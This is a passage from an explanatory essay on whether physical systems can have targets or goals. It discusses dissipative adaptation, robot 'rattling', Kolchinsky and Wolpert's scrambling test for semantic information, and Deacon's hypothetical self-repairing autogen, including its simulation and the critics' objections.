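The target probabilities are inputs to the formula, which works equally well for any others. Keeping 90% of the proteins *misfolded* would also require at least 1.76*r*kT, even though it might kill the cell. We therefore can't use the bound to tell who or what chose the target, or whether anything benefits from it.

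It also doesn't show what keeps the system there. A chemist could lower the energy of the working shape by 2.2kT, perhaps with a small molecule that binds to it. After that one-time change, 90% would be the equilibrium value, and maintaining it would take no energy. Two test tubes could therefore contain the same mixture, one at equilibrium and the other maintained by a constant supply of fuel. If the fuel were cut off, only the second mixture would change.

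Even the fuelled protein stores no target of 90%. If a shortage of ATP made the one-way chaperones work at half speed, the working share would settle at about 83%, and nothing in the protein would raise it again. A living cell does better because it makes both the chaperones and the ATP, so it produces for itself the boundary conditions that are external to the protein.

### Dissipative adaptation

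England has also proposed a way for driven matter to reach an unusual state that nobody chose. He calls it *dissipative adaptation*. The proposal starts from a relation that Gavin Crooks derived in 1999:

probability of a path / probability of the reversed path = e^(Q/kT).

A path here is a detailed sequence of movements, and Q is the heat it releases into the surroundings. The reversed path has the same movements in the opposite order, with the driving force also run backwards. A path that releases 5kT of heat is about 150 times as likely as its reverse.

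England suggests that driven matter changes shape more or less at random, but that the changes during which it absorbs and dissipates a lot of energy are the hardest to undo. Similarly, a hard shake can throw a marble in a dented bowl over a ridge into another dent, where friction turns the energy of the shake into heat, which is no longer available to throw the marble back. As hard-to-undo changes accumulate in driven matter, its shape comes to reflect the particular force that drove it.

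This last step doesn't follow from Crooks's relation alone. Suppose a system could go from state x to either y or z. Lower energy, an easy route between x and y, and more absorbed work can each make y more likely. If every path to y absorbs 5kT and every path to z absorbs 2kT, the difference favours y by a factor of e³, or about 20. That advantage disappears if y is 20 times harder to reach for other reasons. England hypothesizes that large collections of particles have so many possible arrangements that many are about equally accessible, which means the history of absorbed work determines which of them are more likely. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) stresses a related limit of the theory, which favours work-absorbing paths over their own reversals but not necessarily over completely different routes.

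### Springs that come to match a vibration

*Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space* (Kachman, Owen and England, 2017) looked for dissipative adaptation in a simulation. Twenty particles moved along a line in a thick fluid, and springs between them formed and broke at random. By a very rough estimate, the springs could connect the particles in 10³⁹ ways. Each network of springs naturally vibrates at its own set of frequencies and, like a child's swing, absorbs the most energy when pushed at one of them.

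The simulation pushed one particle back and forth at 1.2 times the natural frequency of a single particle on a single spring. Networks with a natural frequency near that of the push then became unusually common. When Kachman and his co-authors changed the frequency of the push, within the range where the networks naturally vibrate, the unusually common frequency shifted with it. The networks also absorbed energy faster than undriven ones would have.

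The reason is that stretched springs were less likely to break in this simulation. Networks that resonated with the push stretched more, so they lasted longer. When Kachman and his co-authors reversed the rule, so that stretched springs broke more easily, resonating networks broke apart. The surviving networks had resonances away from the driving frequency and absorbed *less* energy than undriven networks.

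Kachman and colleagues count both results as dissipative adaptation, because in both cases absorbed work made the changes hard to reverse. That is consistent with England's theory, but it means the theory doesn't by itself predict whether driven matter will end up absorbing more energy or less. The results are also evidence against the idea that the particles were trying to gather energy, since the same general physics applied in both simulations and the rule for breaking springs determined whether absorption rose or fell.

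### Three robots in a ring

In *Low rattling*, Chvykov, Berrueta and colleagues (2021) tested a related idea with small robots. Each robot had three plastic links about 5 centimetres long, joined by two motorised hinges. Its arms did not touch the ground, so a robot on its own could flap them but not travel. Inside a ring, three robots moved by pushing one another. They all repeated the same pattern of arm movements every two seconds. Before each ten-minute run, the experimenters scrambled the starting positions with two minutes of random movements.

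The robots often fell into regular collective "dances", interrupted by spells of disorder. Chvykov and his co-authors explain this with *rattling*, a measure of how erratically the robots move over a short time from a given arrangement *q*:

R(*q*) = ½ ln det C(*q*).

C(*q*) is the covariance matrix of these short movements, a table of how much they vary and how they vary together. Its determinant, det C, is large when the movements scatter widely in many directions. A large but regular movement adds little. The long-run probability of an arrangement is roughly proportional to e^(−γR), where R is its rattling and γ is a constant close to 1. If γ is 1, an arrangement whose rattling is 7 lower than another's is about 1,100 times as likely.

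Sand on a vibrating metal plate behaves similarly. It bounces off the parts that shake hard and collects along the lines that hardly move, although nothing attracts it to them. In simulations that agreed with the experiments, the robots had more than a 99% chance of being in 0.1% of their possible arrangements.

A different pattern of arm movements produced largely different dances. The researchers then made the robots switch at random between two patterns, A and B. They predicted that an arrangement's probability under the mixture would be proportional to

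1 / (1/p_A + 1/p_B),

where p_A and p_B are its probabilities under each pattern alone. An arrangement with a probability of 0.1 under both gets a value of 0.05, while one with 0.1 under A and 0.0001 under B gets only about 0.0001. As this implies, the dances that survived were the ones common to both patterns. When the researchers added random arm movements, the dances gradually dissolved.

This is good evidence that a drive can select a few orderly arrangements out of a great many. It is weaker evidence for dissipative adaptation, because rattling measures how erratically the robots move, not how much energy they absorb. The theory also assumes that the motion is otherwise messy enough to treat as random. According to Georgia Tech's *Rattling Physics with New Math*, the principle was at first too vague to test widely, and the mathematicians Dana Randall and Jacob Calvert have since developed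 a more exact theory of when it should apply.

### Does adaptation to a drive amount to having a target?

The dances are persistent, because they resume after interruptions, and plastic, because the robots reach them from many starting positions. But the pattern of arm movements determines which dances are stable, and a new pattern replaces the old dances with new ones. The swarm does not resist this change, just as a bead tree does not resist a change of voltage.

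Chvykov and his co-authors treat the robots' arm movements as an external drive, even though the batteries and programs that move the arms are inside the robots. This seems right, because the program runs in the same way whatever the robots' positions, and no dance produces or repairs it. The program is therefore not an internalised boundary condition.

Horowitz and England (2017) offer a stronger candidate in *Spontaneous fine-tuning to environment in many-species chemical reaction networks*. They simulated chemicals that reacted in randomly chosen ways, in surroundings that drove the reactions strongly only at rare combinations of concentrations. The mixtures tended to end up in states finely tuned to extremes of this driving. A rare combination that gains access to the energy source can use it to stay away from equilibrium, so it persists. Chemistry World's *Does adaptation lead to a molecular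 Darwinism?* compares the mixtures to giraffes that can reach leaves high in a tree, except that the chemicals reached these states without reproduction or natural selection.

Here the state of the mixture does help to maintain itself. But the article warns against inferring a function from such a good fit, and I think the same warning applies to inferring a target. To show that fitting its surroundings matters to a system, an experimenter would have to disrupt the fit and see whether the system does worse.

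### The scrambling test

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, turned this idea into a formal test. They call information *semantic* if a system needs it to go on existing. They want the test to also work for systems without an evolutionary past, such as artificial cells. In another common approach, which relies on evolutionary history, a frog's response to a small black spot is about flies because frogs that snapped at such spots in the past got fed.

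In the simplest version, an experimenter takes many systems, each in its own surroundings, and swaps them at random. Each system ends up in surroundings of the same general kind, but any match between its state and the details of those surroundings is lost. The experimenter waits a chosen length of time, then compares the swapped systems with ones left in place.

The comparison needs a measure of how well a system has held together, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert call its *viability*. They use the negative of its entropy:

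V = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability that the system is in state x at the end. Their reason is that a living thing has far more ways to be dead than alive. They cite an estimate that only about one in 2^46,000,000 of the possible arrangements of a bacterium's atoms is a living bacterium. A system with high entropy is therefore very unlikely to be alive.

Their simplest example has food in one of two places, with a 50% chance of each. The system has an accurate record of the place and time to visit only one. The *mutual information* between the record x and the food's location y is

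I = Σ p(x, y) log₂[p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y))].

Half the time the record and the food are both on the left, and half the time they are both on the right. Each case contributes ½ log₂(½ ÷ ¼), or half a bit, so the mutual information I is 1 bit. After scrambling, all four combinations each have a probability of ¼, I is zero, and half the systems go to the wrong place.

Suppose that a fed system's body stays in one arrangement, while a starved one falls into any of about a million (2²⁰). Without scrambling, the body's final entropy is zero. With scrambling, it is 11 bits, so viability falls by 11 bits. One of these bits comes from not knowing whether the system starved, and the other 10 come from a one-half chance of starving multiplied by 20 bits of uncertainty about a starved body's arrangement. If the system also carried 1,000 bits about things that made no difference to its survival, scrambling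 those alone would not reduce its viability, so only 1 of its 1,001 bits would be semantic.

The information can give the system access to far more energy than it takes to record. Creating a one-bit record takes at least kT ln 2 of work, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. If the food is a hamburger with a million joules of free energy, a system that loses that bit gets half a million joules less on average.

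Kolchinsky and Wolpert also simulated an agent in the middle of a row of five places, with food equally likely in each. Knowing exactly where the food is takes log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. But the agent can eat food in the middle three places without moving, so it only needs to distinguish "far left", "within reach" and "far right". These have probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so distinguishing them takes 1.37 bits. Scrambling all the information lowered the agent's viability by 22.1 bits after five time steps.

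Kolchinsky and Wolpert then made the agent move *away* from where its record placed the food. Scrambling the record now raised the agent's viability by 13.7 bits, because a random record did less harm than an accurate one. The moth at the light bulb can be understood in the same way. The food-avoiding agent still has 1.37 bits of semantic information, because this amount includes every bit that affects survival, whether it helps or harms. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a system is an agent to the extent that it scores highly on some measure of semantic information, but they don't specify which one. The choice matters because the two agents have the same amount of semantic information, but its value is positive for the food-seeking agent and negative for the food-avoiding one.

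In a more realistic simulation, *Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) applied the test to a forager that could sense nearby food. Gradually scrambling the forager's sense of direction did not affect its viability at first, but once its information fell below a threshold, each further loss made it less viable.

### Keeping going and being kept going

Kolchinsky and Wolpert contrast a rock, a hurricane and a bird that stores food. Swapping rocks between fields won't make them crumble sooner. Swapping hurricanes between similar stretches of warm sea makes little difference over an hour, even though a hurricane needs a constant flow of energy. But if birds are swapped between forests after hiding their food, more of them will die within a year. The hurricane needs surroundings of the right general kind, while the bird also needs its memory to match one particular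 forest.

The same reasoning distinguishes convection rolls from organisms. Any suitable pair of hot and cold plates will keep the rolls turning, so swapping the plates between identical pans changes nothing.

Swapping is less useful when the surroundings do the adjusting. For example, some people with diabetes have an artificial pancreas, a device that measures their blood glucose and delivers insulin. Swapping the devices between people, so that each is set to the wrong readings, could harm them, but the information that kept them well was in the device.

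A second version of the test can distinguish the two cases. It scrambles only the continuing influence of the surroundings on the system, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure by *transfer entropy*, the information that the surroundings' present state gives about the system's next state beyond what the system's own present state gives. A bacterium that swims toward food keeps itself going by responding to its surroundings, so it should do worse if its movements no longer depend on where the food is. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that one could also scramble the system's influence on its surroundings. A patient relies on something else to respond to their glucose by supplying insulin, so they should do worse if the supply no longer depends on their glucose.

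The results depend on the timescale and the measure of viability. Over one hour, the food-storing bird would look much like the hurricane, because it wouldn't have time to starve. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist chooses the measure, and that low entropy doesn't guarantee that a system keeps its identity, since a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy.

The thermostat also shows why it matters where the system's boundary is drawn. If its heater stops responding to the room's temperature, the thermostat itself lasts just as long. But the room's temperature varies more widely, which raises the entropy of a system that includes the room, so the room and thermostat together have semantic information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose choosing the boundary that gives the most semantic information, but that rule would select the heated room over the thermostat without showing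 that anything is good or bad for the room.

The thermostat in the northern cabin is harder to dismiss. It would pass the test even on its own, because the heating protects its circuit board, although the thermostat can't make a new board.

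## The autogen, two reactions that keep each other from running out

The *autogen* is a hypothetical particle modelled on a simple virus. Unlike the thermostat in the cabin, it would make the parts that protect it, because the chemicals inside it would produce the shell that holds them together. Deacon first described it in 2006, and the version below comes from Deacon (2021), *How Molecules Became Signs*. Nobody had built an autogen by then, but it needs only two kinds of process, both common in living things.

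### Stopping without ending

Deacon and García-Valdecasas use the autogen to explain how several self-organised processes that each tend to end themselves could together reach a state that none would reach alone, while each remains able to continue.

The reactions in a finished autogen have stopped, so the question is whether they can start again. Embers under ash hardly burn but can still light fresh wood, whereas a fire that has gone cold can't.

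Evolution can't explain how the first such arrangement arose, because it requires things that already reproduce. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) raises this problem for theories of motivation. These theories often trace an animal's goals to set points, such as a normal body temperature, and rely on evolution to explain the set points.

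### Two catalysts and a shell

A simple virus, such as the polio virus, has a shell of protein molecules around a strand of genetic material. The shell molecules fit together without help, much as molecules join a growing crystal. But the virus can't make its own parts, so it depends on the cell it infects. The autogen would keep the shell and replace the genetic material with *catalysts*, molecules that speed up a reaction and come out of it unchanged. Deacon's scheme has two reactions:

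a → c + n, which catalyst f speeds up

d → f + g, which catalyst c speeds up.

The raw materials are a and d. Molecules c and f each catalyze the reaction that produces the other, an arrangement called *reciprocal catalysis*. The side product n does nothing in the simplest version, but molecules of g join into a closed shell.

Without the shell, the catalysts would multiply and then disappear. Suppose the raw materials have collected in a small pocket of wet rock. If the pocket holds x molecules of each catalyst and the two reactions run equally fast, x changes at the rate

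dx/dt = (ks − δ)x,

where s is the concentration of raw materials, k measures how fast the catalysts work, and δ is the rate at which they drift out of the pocket. If each catalyst molecule at first makes one molecule of the other per minute, and δ is a fifth per minute, the catalysts double about every 52 seconds. But they use up a and d as they multiply. Once s has fallen to a fifth of its starting value, catalysts leave as fast as new ones form. When the raw materials are gone, half the remaining catalysts leave every three and a half minutes. Even if there were 10,000 of them, the pocket would probably be empty an hour later, and a fresh supply of a and d would find nothing to restart the reactions.

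The shell might not finish by itself either. Molecules of g join it more often when more of them are loose in the liquid, but they also fall off. Suppose a complete shell takes 60 molecules, and growth stalls once only 50 are left loose nearby. If the pocket starts with 100, the shell stops growing at 50 molecules, ten short of complete.

When the two processes run together, the catalysts replace the g that the growing shell removes, which keeps the shell from stopping half-built. Another 20 molecules would be enough for this shell to close. Because g forms only where c is at work, shells tend to grow where catalysts are concentrated and to close around some of them. The a and d trapped inside soon run out and the reactions stop, but the catalysts can no longer drift away or use up the raw materials outside.

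A single molecule of f could restart the cycle wherever a and d were plentiful, because it would make c, which would make more f. So the cycle doesn't strictly need the shell to keep the two kinds of catalyst close together, which is the role Deacon, Srivastava and Bacigalupi give it in *The transition from constraint to regulation at the origin of life*. Closeness matters more for forming the shell, because molecules of g have to build up in one place faster than they drift away, and that takes many catalysts working side by side.

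### Damage, repair and duplication

Suppose a closed autogen has 40 molecules of each catalyst inside a shell of 60 molecules. It needs no energy to stay closed, and it may drift for a long time without changing. Eventually the random motion of the surrounding molecules cracks the shell, and the catalysts spill out. If molecules of a and d are nearby, both reactions start again. New molecules of g join the old pieces of shell until a shell closes around some of the catalysts, and the reactions stop.

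If an autogen's shell breaks badly enough, two autogens can form from it. Assuming no g stays loose, a second shell takes 60 new molecules of g, so the second reaction has to run 60 times. Each run also makes one f, which is more than enough for the 40 that the second particle needs. The first reaction has to supply another 40 molecules of c. If the pieces of the old shell have drifted far enough apart, the new material may then close up around two centres.

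Copies could also differ, because a shell sometimes traps a stray molecule as it closes. If the molecule does nothing, each duplication roughly halves the amount in each particle until none is left. But if it joins the reactions and they make more of it, later copies will contain it too. Deacon argues that autogens could therefore evolve without genes, since variants that repaired or copied themselves more reliably would become more common.

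If the shell broke where there was no a or d, or too little free energy to drive the reactions, repair would fail and the contents would scatter. Deacon and colleagues add that a wrong molecule could replace a right one and disrupt the cycle. A shell that closed without either catalyst inside could not make new parts.

In larger autogens, the catalysts could also pair up in many ways that the ring doesn't need. A ring of reactions with n kinds of catalyst has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so five kinds make 10 pairs and twenty make 190, though a simple ring of twenty needs only 20 links. Many of the other pairs could waste raw materials or energy, so Deacon expects autogens of this kind to stay simple. He suggests, more speculatively, that a strand like RNA might later have lined up the catalysts so that the right ones met.

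### A shell that breaks at a better time

An ordinary autogen is as likely to break where raw material is scarce as where it is plentiful. Deacon describes a variant whose shell has places where molecules of d can attach, and each attached molecule weakens the shell. The shell is therefore more likely to break where there is raw material to repair it.

If half of all breaks happen in surroundings too poor for repair, about 3% of ordinary autogens survive five breaks. If the sensitive shell raises the share of breaks in good surroundings from 50% to 90%, about 59% survive.

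The sensitive autogen would also pass a version of Kolchinsky and Wolpert's scrambling test that the ordinary one would fail. If an experimenter moved every particle to a randomly chosen pool just as it broke, the ordinary autogens would do no worse, but the sensitive ones would lose their advantage. This makes the sensitive autogen more like Bickhard's bacterium, which changes what it does when its surroundings change. Deacon also applies Bickhard's term "recursive self-maintenance" to the ordinary autogen, because it rebuilds its capacity to rebuild itself. But it responds to every break the same way, whether or not its surroundings can support a repair.

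### Why work needs constraints, and constraints need work

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues argued in 2008 that energy does work only when something constrains its release, and that making the constraint takes work. Gas in a cylinder illustrates the first claim. When 24 litres of air at room temperature and pressure slowly doubles in volume by pushing a piston into a vacuum, it can do up to about 1,700 joules of work, enough to lift the 10-kilogram box from the first section about 17 metres. If the piston has a large hole in it, the air spreads into the same space without lifting the box.

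Making the cylinder also took work. Someone had to cast and machine it, using machines that were constraints other people had worked to make. An engine's work turns wheels rather than the lathes that make cylinders, so it doesn't produce the constraints the engine depends on.

Deacon thinks the autogen does close the loop. Chemical bonds in a and d supply the energy. The catalysts channel it into making more catalysts and shell molecules, and the shell keeps the catalysts in one place, where they can channel energy again after the next break. Kauffman held that anything able to act on its own behalf must complete a cycle of work that returns it to its starting condition, and a repaired autogen has done this.

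Deacon calls the catalytic phase *endergonic* (taking in free energy) and the assembly of the shell *exergonic* (releasing it). In the usual chemical sense, both would be exergonic. A catalyst can speed up a reaction but can't push it uphill, and by Deacon's account a and d supply the energy. Each step of a repair therefore runs downhill in free energy, as a marble does in a bowl. If a repair works against anything, it works against the scattering of the broken pieces that would happen if the reactions did not restart.

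### What stays when every molecule has gone

Deacon and colleagues find three constraints in the autogen. Reciprocal catalysis concentrates catalysts and shell molecules in one place, and the shell keeps molecules from spreading. The third constraint is that catalysis and shell formation depend on each other. Deacon and García-Valdecasas call this the *hologenic constraint*, and they think it makes the autogen a single thing rather than a mixture of chemicals in a container.

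This dependence can outlast the original molecules. The autogen described above has 140 molecules, counting both catalysts and the shell. After eight rounds of duplication, it has 256 descendants. Even if none of the original molecules were lost, they could be in at most 140 of the descendants, so at least 116 would contain none of them. In those 116, f still makes c, c still makes f and g, and g still encloses the catalysts.

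Deacon and his colleagues therefore call the third constraint formal rather than physical or chemical. They also think it persists while the particle is closed and nothing is reacting. This is reasonable if it means that the same arrangement can exist in different molecules, but the constraint is not an additional force. It consists of facts about which molecules speed up which reactions and where those molecules are. If the contents of a broken autogen scatter across a lake, each molecule keeps its chemical properties, but the two processes no longer support each other.

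The hologenic constraint is also Deacon and García-Valdecasas's answer to the problem of backward causation. In Peirce's terms, the end is a general type, which here is the closed arrangement. The catalysts inside the present shell carry it out. These catalysts make a future shell more likely because of what they are now. Deacon and García-Valdecasas compare this to how a person's idea of a result helps bring it about, though they don't suggest an autogen has ideas.

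### How a boundary condition becomes internal

Catalysis in the rock pocket depends on something that keeps the catalysts from drifting away. A chemist could enclose them in a glass bead, which would be an ordinary external boundary condition because the reactions did not make it and could not replace it if it broke. In the autogen, the reactions make the barrier. The growing shell also needs a steady supply of g, which a chemist could add with a pipette, but in the autogen the catalysts provide it. Each process produces a boundary condition of the other, so each condition is external to the process that needs it but internal to the particle.

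Two experiments could check this. If a chemist altered g so it could no longer form a shell, the catalysts should drift away. If the chemist removed the catalysts from a closed shell and then cracked it, the crack should stay open even with plenty of a and d nearby.

Like a candle flame, the autogen still depends on its surroundings, which must provide a and d, water and a suitable temperature. But the autogen has a limit that the flame lacks, because its catalysis also produces the shell that stops the catalysis.

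The *hypercycle*, which the chemists Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster developed in the 1970s, lacks one too. Each member of a hypercycle is a molecule, such as a strand of RNA, that copies itself and also helps the next member to copy itself, and the last member helps the first. With two members, equal amounts x of each, and unlimited raw materials,

dx/dt = kx²,

because each copying takes one molecule to copy and another to help. Every doubling then takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes ten minutes and the second five, the amounts become infinite within 20 minutes, which is impossible, so something has to stop the growth first. In practice the raw materials run short. Deacon and colleagues object that outside factors such as this supply entirely determine how fast the reactions in a hypercycle run.

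Eigen and Schuster wanted to know how several short molecules could together preserve more information than any one of them could copy reliably, not how growth could be limited. But comparing their hypercycle with the autogen shows why Deacon and García-Valdecasas require more than mutual help. The more the members of a hypercycle help each other, the sooner they exhaust their raw material. In an autogen, the same activity that multiplies the catalysts also encloses them while there is still raw material outside.

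### Five claims about the autogen

Deacon and García-Valdecasas think this is enough for a minimal but real form of teleology, and they claim it is *neither internalist nor externalist*. No molecule of c or g contains a tendency toward repair, so the model doesn't rely on a purpose inherent in living matter. They can agree with field theorists about the parts and still hold that the whole has a direction of its own, because the two processes guide each other.

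Deacon and colleagues also regard the autogen's teleology as *constitutive*, which means that the work directed at an end builds the thing that has that end. They contrast this with Old Faithful, the geyser in Yellowstone. Its regular eruptions keep its temperature and pressure within a range, much as a thermostat would. But the eruptions don't build the channels in the rock that make them regular, and over time they wear those channels away. When an autogen repairs itself, it makes new catalysts and new shell, which it needs for the next repair.

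The claim that an autogen is *targeted* depends on the state in which it stops. Catalysis alone ends with scattered catalysts, and assembly alone may end with an unfinished shell, but together they end with a closed particle that can start again. Deacon and colleagues call this closed form a set point. Nobody chose it, unlike the thermostat's 20 °C, and it depends a good deal on the autogen's own parts. Doubling the supply of a and d might make the shell close sooner or produce more particles, but each shell would still take 60 molecules, because the shape of g determines the shell's size. A bead tree, by contrast, draws more current when the voltage rises.

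Deacon and García-Valdecasas list a closed shell as one of the states in which assembly can end by itself, as it does in ordinary virus shells. Closure alone therefore can't distinguish the target state from a terminal one, so the difference must be that the shell contains catalysts that can rebuild it. An empty shell of the same size and shape would be a terminal state.

They call the autogen *normative* because it can succeed or fail. Deacon and colleagues say that a constraint can only be present or absent, whereas regulation can also go wrong. When an autogen breaks in poor surroundings and scatters, the same autogen that fails to repair itself ceases to exist. Deacon and García-Valdecasas conclude that the target has value for the autogen, which makes the autogen its own beneficiary. The description of failure is convincing, but the conclusion about value also assumes that continuing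 to exist is good for such a particle, which Bedau would not grant without argument.

Finally, they think the model is general because it doesn't depend on these particular molecules. Any two self-organising processes would do if each produced conditions that both supported and limited the other. They hold that two such processes are enough for teleology and that one is too few. The autogen can at most support the first claim, so they still need a reason why a single process could not restrain itself. Some processes appear to, and Deacon and colleagues mention virus shells, which stop growing when they close. They answer that such a process becomes stable only by settling into equilibrium, and can't recover if conditions change and the structure breaks apart. An empty virus shell that breaks open in a solution without loose shell molecules stays broken, because nothing in it can make more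 of them.

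## What a simulation of the autogen showed, and whether it has a goal

Deacon's account of the autogen is an argument about molecules nobody has identified. In *Exploring Constraint*, Leijnen, Heskes and Deacon tested part of that argument with a computer program, the *Autogenic Automaton*. They asked whether shells hold together better when nearby reactions supply their parts than when the same number of parts appear at random places.

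### Shells on a grid

The program replaces the liquid with a grid of 10 by 10 tiles. A run starts with 1,000 particles of raw material, 250 of each of four kinds, on random tiles, and lasts 5,000 steps. At every step each particle has a 10% chance of moving to a neighbouring tile, and particles that share a tile can react. Two of the raw materials combine into a catalyst C, and the other two into a catalyst F and a shell particle G. As in the chemical version, each catalyst speeds up the reaction that makes the other. In the main experiment, two matching raw materials on the same tile have a 0.25% chance of combining at each step without the right catalyst, 22% with one particle of it, and 51% with two.

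Shell particles that meet on a tile stick together. A cluster can take in catalysts from its tile when it gains a particle, and it releases all of them when it loses one. Large clusters are more stable than small ones. At first, a cluster of *n* particles loses one with a probability of 1/2ⁿ per step, which is 25% for two particles and 0.1% for ten.

The measure of order is how unevenly the shell particles occupy the grid:

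H = −(Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ) / log₂ 100,

where pᵢ is the fraction of shell particles on tile *i*. If they all sit on one tile, H is 0. If they are spread evenly over ten tiles, it is 0.5, and over all hundred tiles it is 1. This is an entropy of positions, so it says nothing about heat.

Leijnen and colleagues chose their settings by first searching for values at which clusters formed, reactions bunched together, and both happened on the same tiles. Their results therefore show what the coupling can do in favourable conditions, but not how often such conditions would arise.

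### Making the shells easier to break

After 1,000 steps, they made the clusters more fragile and tracked H over the remaining 4,000. For comparison, they ran the program again without raw materials or catalysts, and at each step added as many shell particles, at random tiles, as the reactions had produced at that step in the original run. They averaged the results over 1,000 runs.

When one change raised a ten-particle cluster's chance of losing a particle from 0.1% to 28% per step, the coupled system stayed ordered, while the comparison runs lost most of their order. The coupled system was also more ordered than the comparison runs after a smaller change, to about 4%. But when the clusters stayed as stable as they had been at the start, the uncoupled shells were more ordered than the coupled ones. When the chance rose to about 83%, even the coupled clusters fell apart.

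Coupling therefore made the shells more orderly when there was damage to repair and it was not too severe, but not in general. This is roughly what one would expect from Deacon's account of the autogen.

The comparison leaves some doubt about why coupling helped. In the coupled runs, new shell particles appear near reactions, and clusters can store catalysts. The comparison runs lack both features, so the clusters may have lasted only because replacement particles appeared nearby, with stored catalysts making no difference. A third set of runs, with the reactions in place but with clusters that could not hold catalysts, would separate the two explanations.

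The program also doesn't conserve matter. At every step, each loose catalyst has a 50% chance of splitting back into its raw materials. When an F splits, its two raw materials can recombine into a new F and produce another shell particle. Shell particles thus come from nothing, and the program deletes loose ones to keep their number down. The chemical autogen's shell saves raw materials and keeps catalysts from drifting away. In the program, raw materials keep coming back and a catalyst usually splits before it moves, so a cluster can protect its catalysts mainly from splitting.

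### Shells that hold more

In another experiment, each new cluster received a random capacity of one to five catalysts. Capacity had no direct effect on how easily a cluster broke, but a cluster's average size was correlated with its capacity only in the coupled runs. Leijnen and colleagues explain that a cluster with more catalysts releases more of them when it breaks, and these make more shell particles to rebuild it.

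The clusters were divided less evenly among the five capacities with coupling than without it. On a scale where 1 means that all five are equally common, the average was 0.649 with coupling and 0.995 without it. A value of 0.649 is about what one would get if just under three of the five capacities were equally common and the rest were missing.

Part of that difference could arise just from having few clusters. If a grid held only five clusters at a time, and their capacities were random, the average would be about 0.70, because five random draws rarely include all five kinds. The paper doesn't give the number of clusters. The link between size and capacity is better evidence that coupling favours some shells over others, because having few clusters would not produce that link by itself.

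Leijnen and colleagues call this selection, but it is selection only in the sense that some kinds of cluster do better than others. A new cluster gets its capacity at random instead of inheriting it, so the simulation doesn't test Deacon's suggestion that autogens could evolve.

The simulation also doesn't model heat, kinetic energy or the dissipation of energy. Leijnen and colleagues acknowledge that they largely ignored the physics of staying far from equilibrium, and that their entropy measure cannot distinguish an ordinary physical constraint from the formal one that is supposed to make the autogen a single thing. The program has no closed shell either, and a cluster can keep growing, whereas the chemical autogen's shell should stop at a fixed size. The simulation therefore supports the claim that two processes can help each other survive damage, but it doesn't show a system reaching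 a target state and stopping there.

### From the grid to the test tube

Deacon's 2021 account of the autogen drew sixteen commentaries. In a reply, *Minimal Properties of a Natural Semiotic System* (2023), Deacon acknowledges that the chemistry is not fully worked out and that the model doesn't specify even the general type of molecule, but predicts that someone will eventually find autogen-like particles in nature, perhaps in seawater or deep petroleum deposits. A search could begin by screening samples for virus-like protein complexes that contain no DNA or RNA.

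Such a screen would turn up many false positives, because viruses often leave empty shells and some bacteria build protein compartments that resemble them. To confirm a result, a chemist would have to break the particles open in a solution of the right raw materials and see whether they rebuilt themselves.

Chemists have already made systems that resemble parts of the autogen. In 2009, Tracey Lincoln and Gerald Joyce reported two RNA enzymes that each join two pieces of RNA to make the other. With a steady supply of pieces, their numbers doubled in about an hour. This is reciprocal catalysis, but it produces no shell, and the reactions continue as long as the experimenter keeps adding material.

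In 2015, Neal Devaraj's group in San Diego came closer to joining the two halves. They made a single catalyst that sits in a membrane and speeds up the production of both new membrane molecules and more of itself. The system lacks the autogen's mutual limit, though. The membrane doesn't cut the catalyst off from its raw materials, so growth doesn't stop the reactions and leave a structure that can restart them later.

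### Is the closed shell only a resting state?

Even if a chemist made an autogen, a sceptic could say that it merely comes to rest, like a marble at the bottom of a bowl, since each step of a repair lowers free energy.

Deacon answers that the closed autogen is stable but far from equilibrium, so breaking it down could release energy. He is right that it is stable but far from equilibrium. Suppose the shell holds 80 catalyst molecules, as in the earlier example, and dissolves in a pocket of liquid a million times its volume. Each molecule then has a million times as much room, and the free energy falls by 80 × kT ln(10⁶), or about 1,100kT. The closed particle is therefore not in its lowest available free-energy state.

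A marble in a dent halfway down a slope and an inflated tyre are also out of equilibrium in this sense. Like the autogen, they don't need a flow of energy to stay as they are. Being out of equilibrium doesn't by itself show that the autogen has a target.

The better reply is that the closed shell is a resting state, like a marble in a dent, but the autogen produces the conditions for its own rest. A marble knocked out of its dent can settle in another only if one already exists. When an autogen breaks near raw materials, its own reactions build the barrier behind which its catalysts come to rest, as if the marble carved a new dent of the same shape each time it was knocked loose.

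Other critics, Don Favareau and Tom Froese, accept the repair but object that the autogen never starts anything, because it reacts only after something outside has broken it. Deacon replies that a dormant seed or spore also does nothing for years, and that nobody considers a battery-powered toy more alive than a seed. On his view, agency depends more on the origin of the constraints that channel energy into useful work than on the source of the energy or what triggers its release.

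The reply is a good answer to the claim that a system with a goal must always be active, but it is less convincing as a comparison between autogens and seeds. Deacon acknowledges that a seed stores energy to begin growing, while a simple autogen stores none for its repairs. A seed also lies dormant through the winter and then grows into a plant that is active for most of its life, whereas an autogen becomes active only long enough to become dormant again.

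Froese, Karelin and Ikegami base their criticism on this difference in *Making mind matter with irruption theory*. A convection cell tends to keep dissipating energy as long as it can, and Deacon wanted a system that could limit that dissipation. In their view, the autogen goes too far the other way, replacing a tendency toward maximum flow with a tendency toward no flow. Living things instead speed up and slow down as conditions change.

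### Representation and discrimination

García-Valdecasas and Deacon claim that the autogen has a target and, more strongly, that it represents that target, has a kind of memory, and discriminates between being intact and being broken. Deacon treats a crack in the shell as a sign of the particle's possible extinction, and the repair as the particle's interpretation of that sign.

They expect the complaint that these are metaphors. They answer that biologists already say a stretch of DNA represents a sequence of amino acids without supposing that DNA has a mind. The autogen presents its own form again in new molecules, so it literally *re-presents* that form.

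This gives the word "represent" a literal but weak meaning, since a photocopier also presents a form again in new material. Deacon recognizes that copying is not enough, and he uses this point to argue against theories that life began with self-copying RNA. A footprint matches the foot that made it, but it isn't *about* the foot until something interprets it. So the autogen represents something only if repair is a form of interpretation.

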